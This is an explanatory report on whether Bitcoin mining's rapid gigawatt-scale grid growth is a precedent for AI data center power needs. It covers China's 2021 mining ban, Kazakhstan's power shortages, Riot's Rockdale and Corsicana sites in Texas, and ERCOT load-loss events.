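# Bitcoin mining as a precedent for rapid gigawatt-scale electricity load growth

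## Why Bitcoin mining is used as evidence about electricity limits

Bitcoin mining is the computing work that keeps the Bitcoin payment network running, for which miners earn new bitcoin. The US Energy Information Administration counted 137 mining facilities in the United States in 2023 and put the combined maximum demand of 101 of them at about 10.3 gigawatts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). Between 2021 and 2026, mining companies connected several gigawatts of new demand to power grids, much of it in Texas, and many then began converting their sites into AI data centers.

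AI developers now want gigawatts of electricity quickly, as Bitcoin miners did, but in larger amounts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. If miners found gigawatts quickly, perhaps AI companies can too, and perhaps a shortage of electricity will not hold back AI progress even if that progress starts to accelerate itself. Judging this inference requires some basic facts about grids and mining.

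### Power, energy and peak demand

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws 1 MW for one hour uses 1 MWh. Few sites draw their maximum all year. In *Data centers and cryptocurrency mining in Texas drive strong power demand growth* (2024), EIA assumed that large computing and industrial sites in Texas would have approval for 9,500 MW by the end of 2025 and would draw 65% of it on average, as such customers had in the past. That is an average draw of about 6,200 MW, or about 54 million MWh over the 8,760 hours in a year.

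Load is the demand for electricity at a given moment. A grid operator must match supply to load continuously, so the few hours of highest load determine how many power plants and lines the system needs. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves about 90% of the state's load. Its record load is just under 86 GW, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), yet 42% of its capacity went unused for half the time in 2024. A grid can therefore have plenty of spare energy over a year but be unable to supply one more gigawatt on a hot August afternoon.

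### How a large site joins the grid

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity long distances from power plants, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it to homes and most businesses. A very large customer usually connects directly to the transmission system through a process called interconnection. Under ERCOT's rules, a "large load" is a single site of 75 MW or more.

The developer first submits a request that gives the location, the amount of power and the date. Engineers then add the proposed site to a computer model of the network at peak demand, look for equipment that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrades. A developer who accepts the cost signs an interconnection agreement. The utility then builds any new lines and the substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Finally, the grid operator clears the site to draw power, which ERCOT calls approval to energize.

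Grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). In an extreme case, Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, by Epoch AI's account. The site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines to run it in the meantime. The best statistics on waiting times cover power plants, which go through a similar but separate queue for grid connections. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signing was 34 months, according to Works in Progress. Requests cost little and operators handle them in order of arrival, so developers file speculative ones, sometimes for the same project in several places. They eventually withdrew 72% of the requests filed since 2000,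 and a withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies of projects further back in the queue.

A developer can shorten the wait by agreeing to disconnect a site from the grid at peak hours. Engineers test each site against peak conditions, so the site may then not need every upgrade before it opens. Works in Progress cites one estimate that most of the United States could take on 76 GW of new load if the new customers disconnected for 22 hours a year. The magazine calls this a trilemma because a data center can be large, connect quickly or have guaranteed service at all hours, but not all three.

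Four different figures come out of this process, and headlines often mix them up:

- Power requested is the total in the queue. ERCOT's stood at about 226 GW in December 2025, far above the state's record load.
- Power approved is what the operator has cleared sites to draw.
- Power in use is what meters record, and ERCOT's "observed peak" is the highest such reading from approved large loads.
- Power usable for AI is smaller again. Engineers call it critical IT load, meaning the power that reaches the computers after cooling and losses.

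Lawson and colleagues report that roughly half of data center electricity runs the computing equipment, and cooling typically takes another 40%. Mines use a much smaller share for cooling and other overhead. Cambridge researchers who estimate Bitcoin's power use assume that a mine draws 1.01 to 1.20 times what its machines consume. A 100 MW mine converted to AI would therefore support less than 100 MW of AI computers.

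### How mining turns electricity into money

Bitcoin has no central bookkeeper. Instead, miners compete to add "blocks" of recent transactions to a shared ledger. A miner wins by finding a number that, when combined with the block's data and put through a fixed formula, gives a result that begins with enough zeros. No known method is faster than guessing, so miners run specialized chips that make trillions of guesses a second. Anyone can check a winning number at once, which is why the system is called "proof of work". The winner receives 3.125 new bitcoin plus transaction fees. A mine needs no customers nearby and sends very little data, so it can earn the same reward in west Texas as in Kazakhstan, and its owner can place the machines wherever power is cheap and the authorities allow it.

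The total reward does not grow when more miners join, because the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes. That makes 144 blocks and 450 new bitcoin a day, worth about $32 million at the 5 March 2026 price of about $70,995. If miners spent all of it on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they could run about 27 GW around the clock, or twice that if the price doubled. Total consumption therefore tends to rise and fall with the Bitcoin price. A US Department of Energy model described by the Congressional Research Service links each $1,000 monthly rise in the price to an extra 0.58 million MWh of mining consumption in the United States. More efficient machines use less electricity per guess, and owners of old ones drop out, but miners use much of the saving to make more guesses. An Antminer S9 uses about 98 joules per trillion guesses, and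 a recent hydro-cooled S19 XP about 21. Between March 2018 and March 2026, the network's guesses per second rose from 26 quintillion to between 840 and 1,600 quintillion.

Mines are also simple to build. The chips do only one job, and each guess is independent of the others, so a power cut costs the owner only the revenue from the lost hours. A mine can be rows of fan-cooled machines in a metal shed or shipping container, with a modest internet connection and little or no backup power. Some operators put mines on trailers and take them to gas wells that have no pipeline. Data centers typically have backup generators, and AI training also needs fast links between thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a very large AI data center takes one to three years to build, with some projects above 1 GW taking longer.

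### The AI research cascade

An AI research cascade is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those speed up research further. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of this kind in 1965. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, restates a recent economic model of it:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

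A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power (compute) can do. C is the compute that a developer devotes to research, and δ is a productivity constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency speeds up the next enough that the growth rate keeps rising, even if C stays constant.

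More chips need more electricity, so a shortage of grid connections would limit C. In this model, that would slow the loop but not stop it. With λ at 0.5, ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast. But this assumes that better software can make up for missing hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the alternative, in which AI researchers and the compute for their experiments are strong complements. Adding researchers without compute then achieves little, and the loop can go only as fast as new compute arrives. In that case, the loop's speed could depend on the time to power, which is the period from a developer's commitment to a site until the site draws its planned load. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the loop would depend so heavily on new sites. Measured in computation, language models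 learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, so software could improve a great deal on existing machines.

Sources also disagree about whether electricity is the tightest limit on compute. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), assumes that it is. Works in Progress agrees that power is the bottleneck but attributes the problem to connections rather than generation. Ho, Edelman, You and Denain disagreed in a December 2025 newsletter, which appears on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page under the line that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

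### The precedent argument

Bitcoin mining is a test case in the dispute over electricity limits. No published author seems to have argued all the way from Bitcoin mines to an AI research cascade, so the argument below is pieced together from claims that different writers have made separately.

1. Bitcoin miners obtained gigawatts of grid power quickly.
2. They could do so because they went wherever power was available, built simple sites fast, and could switch off when the grid ran short.
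3. AI sites share those features, or could acquire them.
4. So limited grid capacity need not stop an AI research cascade.

Parts of the argument are easy to find. Axios' *AI operators could literally follow Bitcoin miners to power sources* (2024) presents mining as a source of lessons for AI companies looking for electricity. The Energy Mag's *The Same Engine Behind Bitcoin and AI* (2026) comes close to the third step by claiming that both industries rest on the same underlying system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer and investor who expects AI to improve very fast, does not mention Bitcoin mines in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 chapter of his *Situational Awareness* series. His precedents there for a huge buildout are railways, telecoms and wartime borrowing, and he wonders when technology companies will start buying aluminum smelters for their gigawatt-class power contracts.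 His fund has, however, bought shares in the mining company Cipher Mining, and Fortune (2026) interprets its portfolio as a bet that electricity and computing capacity are the real bottlenecks.

The argument depends most on its second step, which is a claim about causes. Miners may have done well because of how they build and operate, in which case others can copy them. They may also have done well because they arrived when some grids had spare capacity, in which case their success is much weaker evidence for latecomers. Scale is another difficulty, because hundreds of planned data centers would each need more than 300 MW, and the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* finds no precedent in the history of utilities for growth of that size and speed. The conclusion is also modest, since "need not stop" allows for a grid that delays a cascade by years.

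### Two meanings of "price-insensitive"

People often say that AI companies do not care what electricity costs. This can mean that a company will pay a great deal to get connected, including for land near a substation, line upgrades, or a place on a grid that can serve it soon. It can also mean that the company will keep its machines running whatever power costs in a given hour. A customer can be insensitive to one of these costs and highly sensitive to the other. The difference matters to grid operators, who can accommodate a new site more easily if it cuts its power use when demand peaks.

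Rough estimates suggest why miners and AI companies might respond differently to hourly power prices. At the Bitcoin price and network size of March 2026, an S19 XP mining machine would have earned roughly $40 to $76 per MWh used, ignoring transaction fees and cooling, so its owner would have done better to switch it off whenever power cost more than that. For an AI chip, Aschenbrenner's 2024 figures are about $25,000 for an Nvidia H100, roughly as much again for the rest of the cluster, and about 1.4 kilowatts of site power per chip. If the chip runs constantly for four years, it must earn about $1,000 per MWh to recover that outlay. An owner who expects to earn that much has little reason to shut down when power costs $200 per MWh.

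These calculations do not show how much a mining or AI company will pay for a connection, because that depends on how much it loses by waiting. A data center that will not stop computing can sometimes still leave the grid for a few hours by switching to its own generators or batteries. In Axios' *Bitcoin miners offer solution to AI power demand* (2024), miners advised AI companies to offer flexibility in exchange for better power contracts, but the article adds that AI providers will probably never power down as quickly as mines, which can do so almost instantly.

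## China's 2021 ban and the move of mining to Kazakhstan and the United States

For most of Bitcoin's history as an industry, miners worked mainly in China. In September 2019, when researchers at the University of Cambridge began tracking locations, China had 75.5% of the network's computing power, the United States 4.1% and Kazakhstan 1.4%. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that by April 2021 China's share had already fallen to 46%, while the American share had risen to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's to 8.2%. The ban that followed made owners unplug several gigawatts of machines within weeks. The network regained its lost computing power in about five months.

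### The shutdown and the recovery, month by month

In April 2021, officials in Beijing asked data center operators how much electricity they used for cryptocurrency mining, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Hash Rate Hits New All-time High*. In May, regulators barred financial institutions from offering Bitcoin services, and late that month the authorities began to ration miners' power. The government's Financial Stability and Development Committee then banned mining outright. By early July, shutdown orders in Xinjiang and Sichuan had put millions of machines on the second-hand market, according to The Block's *Bitcoin’s mining revenue per TH/s recovers to mid-May level* (2021). *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) dates the formal start of the ban to September. Beijing's stated reason was to burn less coal, but coal prices were also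 rising and the government was tightening its control over electronic payments.

Analysts track the ban's effect through the hashrate, the number of guesses all miners together make each second. It is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of guesses per second. Analysts infer it from how fast new blocks appear, and because luck affects that speed, they prefer averages over several days. The seven-day average fell from 180.82 EH/s in May to 84.79 EH/s in under two months. The lowest single-day estimate was 57.47 EH/s, on 27 June.

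With fewer machines guessing, blocks arrived every 13.9 minutes instead of every ten, and one on 1 July took 129 minutes. The Bitcoin software resets the mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, and in early July it made the largest cut in its history, 27.9% (Copeland, *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%*). After a fourth consecutive cut in mid-July, the difficulty was 45% below its May level, according to The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021). Each guess then earned about 1.8 times as much bitcoin as in May, which gave owners of idle machines a strong reason to find a site with power quickly.

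The hashrate recovered faster than industry experts had predicted in July. By early September it had risen as much as 55% from its low, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining* (2021). It was still about 15% below its peak in mid-October, and the seven-day average passed its May high around the start of December. The Cambridge researchers, using daily figures, call the recovery almost complete on 21 December, at 193.64 EH/s. In February 2022 the network set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

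### The fall in gigawatts

Power draw is the hashrate multiplied by the machines' efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), where a terahash is a trillion guesses. One EH/s is a million terahashes per second, so at 1 J/TH it takes 1 MW. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) estimates that the average machine running in 2021 used 63.6 J/TH, or 63.6 MW per EH/s.

- Peak week: 180.82 EH/s × 63.6 MW = about 11,500 MW
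- Lowest week: 84.79 EH/s × 63.6 MW = about 5,400 MW
- Fall: about 6,100 MW, or 6.1 GW

The efficiency figure is the weak point. It comes from the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which assumes that miners use a mix of the machines that are profitable at current prices. Until 2023 the index gave every profitable model under five years old an equal share of the hashrate. This put too many old machines into its estimate for 2021, when high Bitcoin prices made almost any machine profitable. The resulting figure of 74.2 J/TH implies a fall of 7.1 GW. Helmy, Nuzzi and colleagues, in *Coin Metrics’ State of the Network*, instead identify machine models by patterns that their chips leave in the winning numbers (nonces). In May 2023 they put the network's draw 16% below the Cambridge estimate. Cooling and other overhead add to the draw. A fair range for the fall is therefore 5 to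 8 GW.

A separate calculation for China alone gives a similar result. China's miners produced 70.9 EH/s in May, according to Cambridge figures quoted in *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021). At 63.6 MW per EH/s, that is 4.5 GW. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry, puts China's mining load at about 5 GW at one point.

The recovery in hashrate probably required less power than the fall had freed, because it relied partly on newer, more efficient machines. Some machines had also never left their original sites. The return to the same hashrate in December therefore does not mean that miners had found a full 6 GW of new grid supply in five months.

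### How researchers locate the machines

Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its guesses and shares the rewards. Each machine connects to the pool's servers, so the pool can see its IP address, which normally indicates a country. Cooperating pools add up the hashrate by country and send only the totals to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which extrapolates them to the whole network. According to the Centre's *Methodology*, the sample is three or four pools with 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, most of them once headquartered in China. ViaBTC, one of the four, stopped supplying data after November 2021.

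A miner can defeat this method by connecting through a relay computer, such as a virtual private network (VPN) server or proxy, so that the pool sees the relay's address instead of the miner's. Germany and Ireland together had about 9% of the measured hashrate in August 2021, though the researchers know of no significant mining in either country. Relays delay messages, and a miner who announces a block too late loses the reward, so miners who want to hide prefer relays close to home. The researchers think the distortion is modest in normal times.

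Mining pools reported no Chinese hashrate in July and August 2021, then 30.47 EH/s in September, 22.29% of the world total. Miners could not have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests, more plausibly, that many Chinese miners kept running through the summer, using foreign relays to hide their location, and then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones.

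From August to September 2021, the world hashrate rose by about 16 EH/s, from 121 to 137, while China's reported hashrate rose by 30 EH/s. Reported hashrate outside China must therefore have fallen by about 14 EH/s, even though mining in Kazakhstan was still growing. Some of that drop may come from mines that closed, but the simplest explanation is that close to 1 GW of Chinese machines had been counted in other countries in August.

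The table gives the shares before the ban, just after it, and in the last month Cambridge published. In that last month, the United States had 38%, China 21% and Kazakhstan 13%. The Congressional Research Service dates these figures to December 2021, while the Cambridge article dates them to January 2022. The power column uses 63.6 MW per EH/s and excludes cooling.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | December 2021 or January 2022 | Approximate power at the last date |
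|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 4,500 MW |
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 2,500 MW |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1,600 MW |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 560 MW |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 15 MW |

### Relocated, new and hidden machines

No one has measured how much of the recovery came from each source, but the Cambridge figures give rough bounds. Between May 2021 and January 2022, reported hashrate outside China rose by about 58 EH/s, from 90 to 148, while China's fell by about 31 EH/s, from 71 to 40.

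Relocation explains at most 31 of the 58 EH/s, a little over half, or about 2 GW. That assumes every lost Chinese machine went abroad and started up again, and some owners surely scrapped or stored theirs. The rest, at least 27 EH/s or so, must have come from new machines or from old ones brought back into use. New machines were available. In Neumueller's revised model, machines released during 2021 made up 20.9% of the network's hashrate at the end of that year, or roughly 39 EH/s. The newest model from Canaan, one of the three main manufacturers, made up 44.8% of the hashrate the company sold from 2017 to 2021. Neither figure separates machines that started up before the ban from those that started after it.

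Covert mining in China accounts for the remaining 40 EH/s, about 2.5 GW. Some of it ran all summer and so was not part of the recovery, and some came back on after the low in late June. Errors in the location data affect all of these numbers. If Chinese miners were still using foreign relays in January, covert mining was larger than estimated here and growth abroad was smaller.

Even so, mining probably added less than 4 GW of net load to grids outside China in those eight months (58 × 63.6 MW = 3.7 GW), well below the 6 GW estimated from hashrate alone.

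### Kazakhstan, where load outran supply

Kazakhstan was an obvious destination because it borders China, its coal-fired power was cheap, and companies had been building industrial mines in the north, near big Soviet-era power stations, since 2017. After the Chinese announcement, a sales manager at Enegix, which had just created a 180 MW mine, was taking dozens of calls a day from owners in China who wanted somewhere to plug in their machines. Trucks carried the machines across the border. Mining in Kazakhstan reached 21.9 EH/s in August and peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October.

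On 30 September 2021, about four months after China's crackdown began, Kazakhstan's government announced that electricity consumption had risen 7% in a year and blamed mining data centers (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2021). It also relayed a warning from KEGOC, the national grid operator, that a shortage had begun. For the whole year, consumption rose 6.1%, to 113.89 million MWh, compared with the usual 2% or so. In the south, where supply was weakest, it rose 12%.

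KEGOC estimated Kazakhstan's mining load at no more than 1 GW, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan's Power Shortages* (2021), while the October hashrate implies 1.7 GW. The consumption figures fit the lower number better. If mining caused all the growth beyond the usual 2%, it added about 4.4 million MWh over the year. That is an average of 500 MW, the same as for a load that climbed steadily from zero to 1 GW. Part of the gap between the two estimates may be due to Chinese miners who were using Kazakh relays, and part to mines in western Kazakhstan that ran on gas wells without a grid connection.

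Only about 15 GW of Kazakhstan's 20.1 GW of available power plants was operating in February 2022, which made a 1 GW mining load harder to supply. The energy minister said that old plants kept breaking down or were under repair, and that renewable plants added little (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Amendments in the field of electric power industry, construction of generating plants*, 2022). Two plants in the northern town of Ekibastuz had repairs scheduled for November 2021, and The Diplomat calculated that the plant outages that autumn removed more power than mining used. The north had surplus power, but the lines to the south were too weak to carry it to the cities that lacked power. The political economist Almas Chukin called mining "the straw that broke the camel’s back", as it added load to a system that was already failing.

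After blackouts struck six regions from October 2021, Kazakhstan's grid operator, KEGOC, decided that when the grid failed it would cut off the 50 registered mining companies first, according to Hypebeast's *Rampant Crypto Mining in Kazakhstan Has Caused Power Shortages* (2021). The energy ministry blamed the power deficit on unregistered "gray" miners, but KEGOC could not easily find them. Estecahandy interviewed a small miner who had declared her mines to pay the proper tariff. Electricity company officials then arrived with police to shut her down, and one officer laughed that they had found her only because she had declared. She knew of undeclared mines that kept running.

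In January 2022 Kazakhstan's grid operator, KEGOC, cut off all registered miners. CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022) reported that a KEGOC memo dated 21 January told miners they would have no supply from 24 January to the end of the month. The head of the miners' association said in Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid* that supply had stopped as early as 17 January. On 25 January, a day after the official cut-off, a blackout hit southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan.

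Many accounts connect the blackout with mining, and Estecahandy treats it as the climax of months of overconsumption. KEGOC's *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022) instead traces it to a short circuit at an Uzbek power station that removed more than 1,500 MW. Uzbekistan drew the missing power through Kazakhstan's north–south lines, the lines overloaded, and automatic protection disconnected the south. KEGOC states that it did not attribute the failure to miners. The operator's account is more convincing because it had little reason to protect miners and had already switched off the legal ones. The blackout is therefore poor evidence of how mining affects a grid, much weaker than the autumn shortages.

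After the blackout, the government cracked down on gray-sector mines. Officials shut sites with 202 MW of capacity in February, and in March the Financial Monitoring Agency announced that 106 mines had closed, 51 of them by force. The investigations also showed how some mines had connected so quickly. One, in a former textile factory, had allegedly bribed staff at the local grid company and electricity supplier with up to 1.5 million tenge, about $3,000. Others belonged to people close to the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev. One of Estecahandy's sources described utility employees who connected buildings on instruction without learning that they were mines. These mines connected quickly because they avoided the studies and upgrades that slow an ordinary connection, so their speed does not show how fast a lawful connection can be.

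By July 2022, fewer than half of Kazakhstan's 330 registered mining companies were operating. A law in force since April 2023 licenses both sites and machines and keeps mines away from residential areas. Miners also have to buy electricity from abroad, in practice from Russia. In a 2024 survey that covered about 48% of the network, Kazakhstan had 2.6% of reported power consumption and the United States 75.4%. The survey assigned miners to countries by their headquarters, so its shares are not exactly comparable with the Cambridge shares, but Kazakhstan's decline is too large for this difference to explain.

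Iran also restricted mining over concerns about grid reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its reported hashrate fell from 3.75 EH/s (roughly 240 MW) in August 2021 to 0.23 EH/s in January 2022. The true fall could be smaller, because Iranian miners may have hidden their locations, as Chinese miners did.

### Why the move was fast, and where it stopped

Miners relocated quickly partly because, unlike companies in most industries, they were used to moving their equipment across the country for cheaper electricity. Before the ban, Chinese miners moved their machines every year, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back to coal-powered Xinjiang in the dry season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% within one rainy season.

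Buildings and grid connections were harder to find than machines. The Block reported in June 2021 that hosting companies outside China did not have enough vacant space for all the Chinese miners who wanted it, and Neumueller cites evidence that even new machines sat in warehouses for lack of space. The United States had more room than anywhere else. Its hashrate rose from 26.18 EH/s in June 2021 to 70.97 EH/s in January 2022, adding at most 2.8 GW of load. Georgia had about 31% of American mining at the end of 2021, while Texas, which later became the center of the industry, had 11%.

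The relocation is therefore evidence only that miners can fill spare capacity within months. The large American grid had a few gigawatts of it in 2021, spread over many sites. In Kazakhstan, roughly 1 GW of new load was enough to cause a shortage by autumn and a power cut-off for miners by January. The government's response included plans to build seven generating units in the south, totaling about 3,050 MW, by 2026.

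## Rockdale and Corsicana, two Texas sites from announcement to power

Riot Platforms, a mining company based in Colorado, runs two of the largest Bitcoin mines in Texas. The one at Rockdale, northeast of Austin, is beside a closed aluminum smelter, while the one near Corsicana, south of Dallas, is on land with no industrial past. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much time an existing grid connection saves. Rockdale had 700 MW of capacity about three years after its first developer announced it. Corsicana, planned at 1 GW, had 400 MW after nearly three years, and Riot does not expect to deliver the next block of capacity until September 2027.

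Both figures are for developed capacity, the power that the buildings and electrical equipment can supply. Actual use is lower, partly because Riot earns credits for switching off its machines when power prices are high.

### What the smelter left at Rockdale

Alcoa opened its Rockdale smelter in 1952, close to deposits of lignite, a soft brown coal. Aluminum smelting needs a very large electric current around the clock, and the neighboring Sandow power station supplied it by burning the lignite. The smelter could eventually make about 267,000 tonnes a year. At a typical 15 MWh per tonne, it would have drawn roughly 460 MW (267,000 × 15 ÷ 8,760). Alcoa stopped production in 2008 and decided in 2017 to close the plant permanently. Sandow, with about 1,100 MW of generating capacity, shut in January 2018.

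The closures left high-voltage lines, a switching station where they met, and a large tract of industrial land with few neighbors. Transmission lines can carry power in both directions, so the lines that had carried Sandow's output to the rest of Texas could bring a similar amount back, which saved time on building transmission. But the closures also removed 1,100 MW of supply from the ERCOT grid, and the miners who moved in had to draw on power stations elsewhere.

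Bitmain, the Chinese maker of Antminer machines, came first, announcing a $500 million project at the smelter site in August 2018 that it hoped to open early the next year. The Bitcoin price then fell by about half, and Bitmain cut the project back. The mine opened in October 2019 with only a few tens of megawatts, a delay that the grid did not cause. Bitdeer, a Bitmain spinoff, later expanded it to about 560 MW.

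Whinstone US, a data center developer, announced a second mine nearby in November 2019, with a target of 1 GW by the end of 2020. The first machines started during 2020, but the site had only 300 MW of capacity when Riot bought the company in May 2021. Riot added 400 MW, bringing the site to 700 MW around the end of 2022. A winter storm that December damaged cooling pipes in two of the new buildings and kept some machines off for months.

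Rockdale has not grown since. Riot Platforms' *Rockdale* page still lists 700 MW in seven buildings. The company did not own the land under them until January 2026, according to the filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, so for its first six years the mine depended on a lease as well as an inherited grid connection.

### Corsicana without that inheritance

Riot announced Corsicana in April 2022. CapEdge, which compares the wording of successive filings, lists "Corsicana", "gigawatt", "substation" and "transmission" among the new words in the company's next quarterly report. Riot had chosen about 265 acres in Navarro County, close to an existing switching station on the high-voltage network, but the site had no substation of its own.

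Riot planned to begin mining in July 2023, after building and energizing the substation, but did not energize it until April 2024, nine months late. Long delivery times for transformers and high-voltage breakers in those years are a likely cause, though the dates alone cannot establish this.

The buildings then filled quickly. Riot Platforms' *Form 10-K* for 2024 records that the company finished the first 400 MW that year and that its total hashrate rose from 12.4 EH/s at the end of 2023 to 31.5 EH/s at the end of 2024. If the new machines used about 21 J/TH, as a recent hydro-cooled Antminer does, the extra 19.1 EH/s drew about 400 MW. Some of those machines were in Kentucky, where Riot bought two mines in 2024, and others may have gone to Rockdale, but Corsicana was probably drawing several hundred megawatts by the end of the year.

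Progress after that depended on what Riot wanted to build. In early 2025 the company hired a consultant to study whether the remaining 600 MW could serve AI instead of more mining. On Riot Platforms' *RIOT Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, executives reported that the company had bought another 67 acres next door and designed a 1 GW data center campus, and they described the full gigawatt as approved. The substation still had to be expanded, and on Riot Platforms' *RIOT Q4 2025 Earnings Call* executives said they expected it to reach 1 GW within 12 months, by early 2027.

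In November 2026, Riot Platforms (2026) announced that an AI developer had leased the whole Corsicana campus, with the last block of power due in July 2028. If Riot keeps to that schedule, the campus will reach its planned size a little over six years after Riot first announced the project.

### Time to power and the slowest steps

Times in the table run from each site's public announcement, because the dates of the earlier private commitments are harder to establish. The Rockdale column covers the mine Riot now owns, not Bitmain's.

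| | Rockdale | Corsicana |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Closed smelter and power station | Undeveloped land near a switching station |
| Announcement | November 2019 | April 2022 |
| First power | During 2020 | April 2024 |
| First large block | 300 MW by May 2021 | 400 MW by the end of 2024 |
| Capacity reached | 700 MW around the end of 2022 | 400 MW of a planned 1,000 MW |
| Average growth | About 225 MW a year | About 150 MW a year to the end of 2024, or 90 MW a year to November 2026 |

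Time to power, strictly the time to reach planned load, was about three years at Rockdale if the plan is taken as 700 MW. The site never reached the 1 GW that Whinstone originally planned, and Corsicana has not reached its planned load either.

At Corsicana, the substation took 24 of the 32 months from announcement to 400 MW. Once the power was on, Riot added capacity at a rate equivalent to 600 MW a year, faster than at any stage at Rockdale. Rockdale already had a strong grid connection. Its first power arrived within about a year, and building construction then limited how fast the site grew. The existing connection therefore let the first machines start roughly a year sooner than at Corsicana. The saving over the first 400 MW was smaller, because Whinstone and Riot together took about two years to reach that level at Rockdale.

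Two sites are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. Whinstone built during a rising Bitcoin market, and Riot designed Corsicana with a more elaborate cooling system that keeps the machines in tanks of fluid. The slow second phase at Corsicana is also weak evidence about the grid, because Riot spent much of 2025 deciding what to build and looking for a tenant.

Sites like Rockdale are also scarce. Other miners have found some, including Coinmint, which mines in a former Alcoa smelter at Massena, New York. But the capacity at each closed factory is limited. At Rockdale, Riot's 700 MW and Bitdeer's 560 MW already add up to slightly more than Sandow used to generate. Aschenbrenner suggests that technology companies might buy working smelters for their power contracts, which would add to the supply of sites but shut down a smelter each time.

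### Why electronic loads drop off together

A Texas site with a substation, an approval and a finished building can still face a limit on how much power it may draw, because of how its computers react to brief faults on the grid.

When lightning or broken equipment causes a short circuit on a transmission line, the voltage drops across the surrounding area. Circuit breakers normally disconnect the damaged line within about a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. During the dip, an electric heater gives off less heat, but a computer's power supply draws more current to keep its power constant, since power is voltage multiplied by current. At 70% of normal voltage, it needs about 143% of normal current (1 ÷ 0.7). ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) describes this behavior in large electronic loads. Many sites protect their equipment by disconnecting it when the voltage drops too far. A load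 that stays connected through the dip has "voltage ride-through" capability.

A mine contains thousands of similar machines, often with similar protection settings, and several mines may be near the same power lines, so one fault can disconnect many machines at once. Power stations cannot cut their output that fast, so for a few seconds they produce more electricity than customers use. The surplus speeds up their generators and raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 cycles a second (60 Hz). A small rise is harmless, but a large one can trigger the power stations' own protection systems, shutting the stations down and possibly turning the surplus into a shortage. ERCOT also worried that high frequency could make more electronic loads disconnect, and supported a higher frequency limit that these loads would have to tolerate.

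ERCOT began to see such losses of load in 2022. In ERCOT (2024), engineers reviewed several of them:

- On 12 October 2022, about 60 customers in West Texas cut their demand by 415 MW in total. Seven large loads, all of them crypto mines, accounted for 107 MW. Frequency rose to 60.086 Hz.
- On 31 October 2022, about 100 customers in the Dallas–Fort Worth area dropped about 500 MW after a breaker was slow to clear a fault. Frequency reached 60.132 Hz, and no large load was among them.
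- In a third event, a failed breaker left the voltage low in Far West Texas for 19 cycles, about a third of a second. Hundreds of customers dropped about 1,560 MW, and ten large loads contributed.

Mines were therefore not the only customers to drop off, and two of these faults lasted unusually long. The role of mines is clearer in later records. ERCOT (2025) lists 24 events in areas with many large electronic loads, and every load involved was a crypto mine. Eight events involved four sites in Central Texas with 890 MW of approved demand, and another four involved seven sites in Far West Texas with 1,785 MW. ERCOT did not name the sites.

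The effect on the grid was small. Frequency typically rose to between 60.02 and 60.04 Hz and recovered within two minutes, according to *Engaging with Large Loads*, a post from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers. The share of demand that disappeared varied widely between events, perhaps because the voltage fell further at some sites or because their protection settings differed. In some cases a site lost power only because breakers had disconnected the line that served it, which no ride-through capability can prevent.

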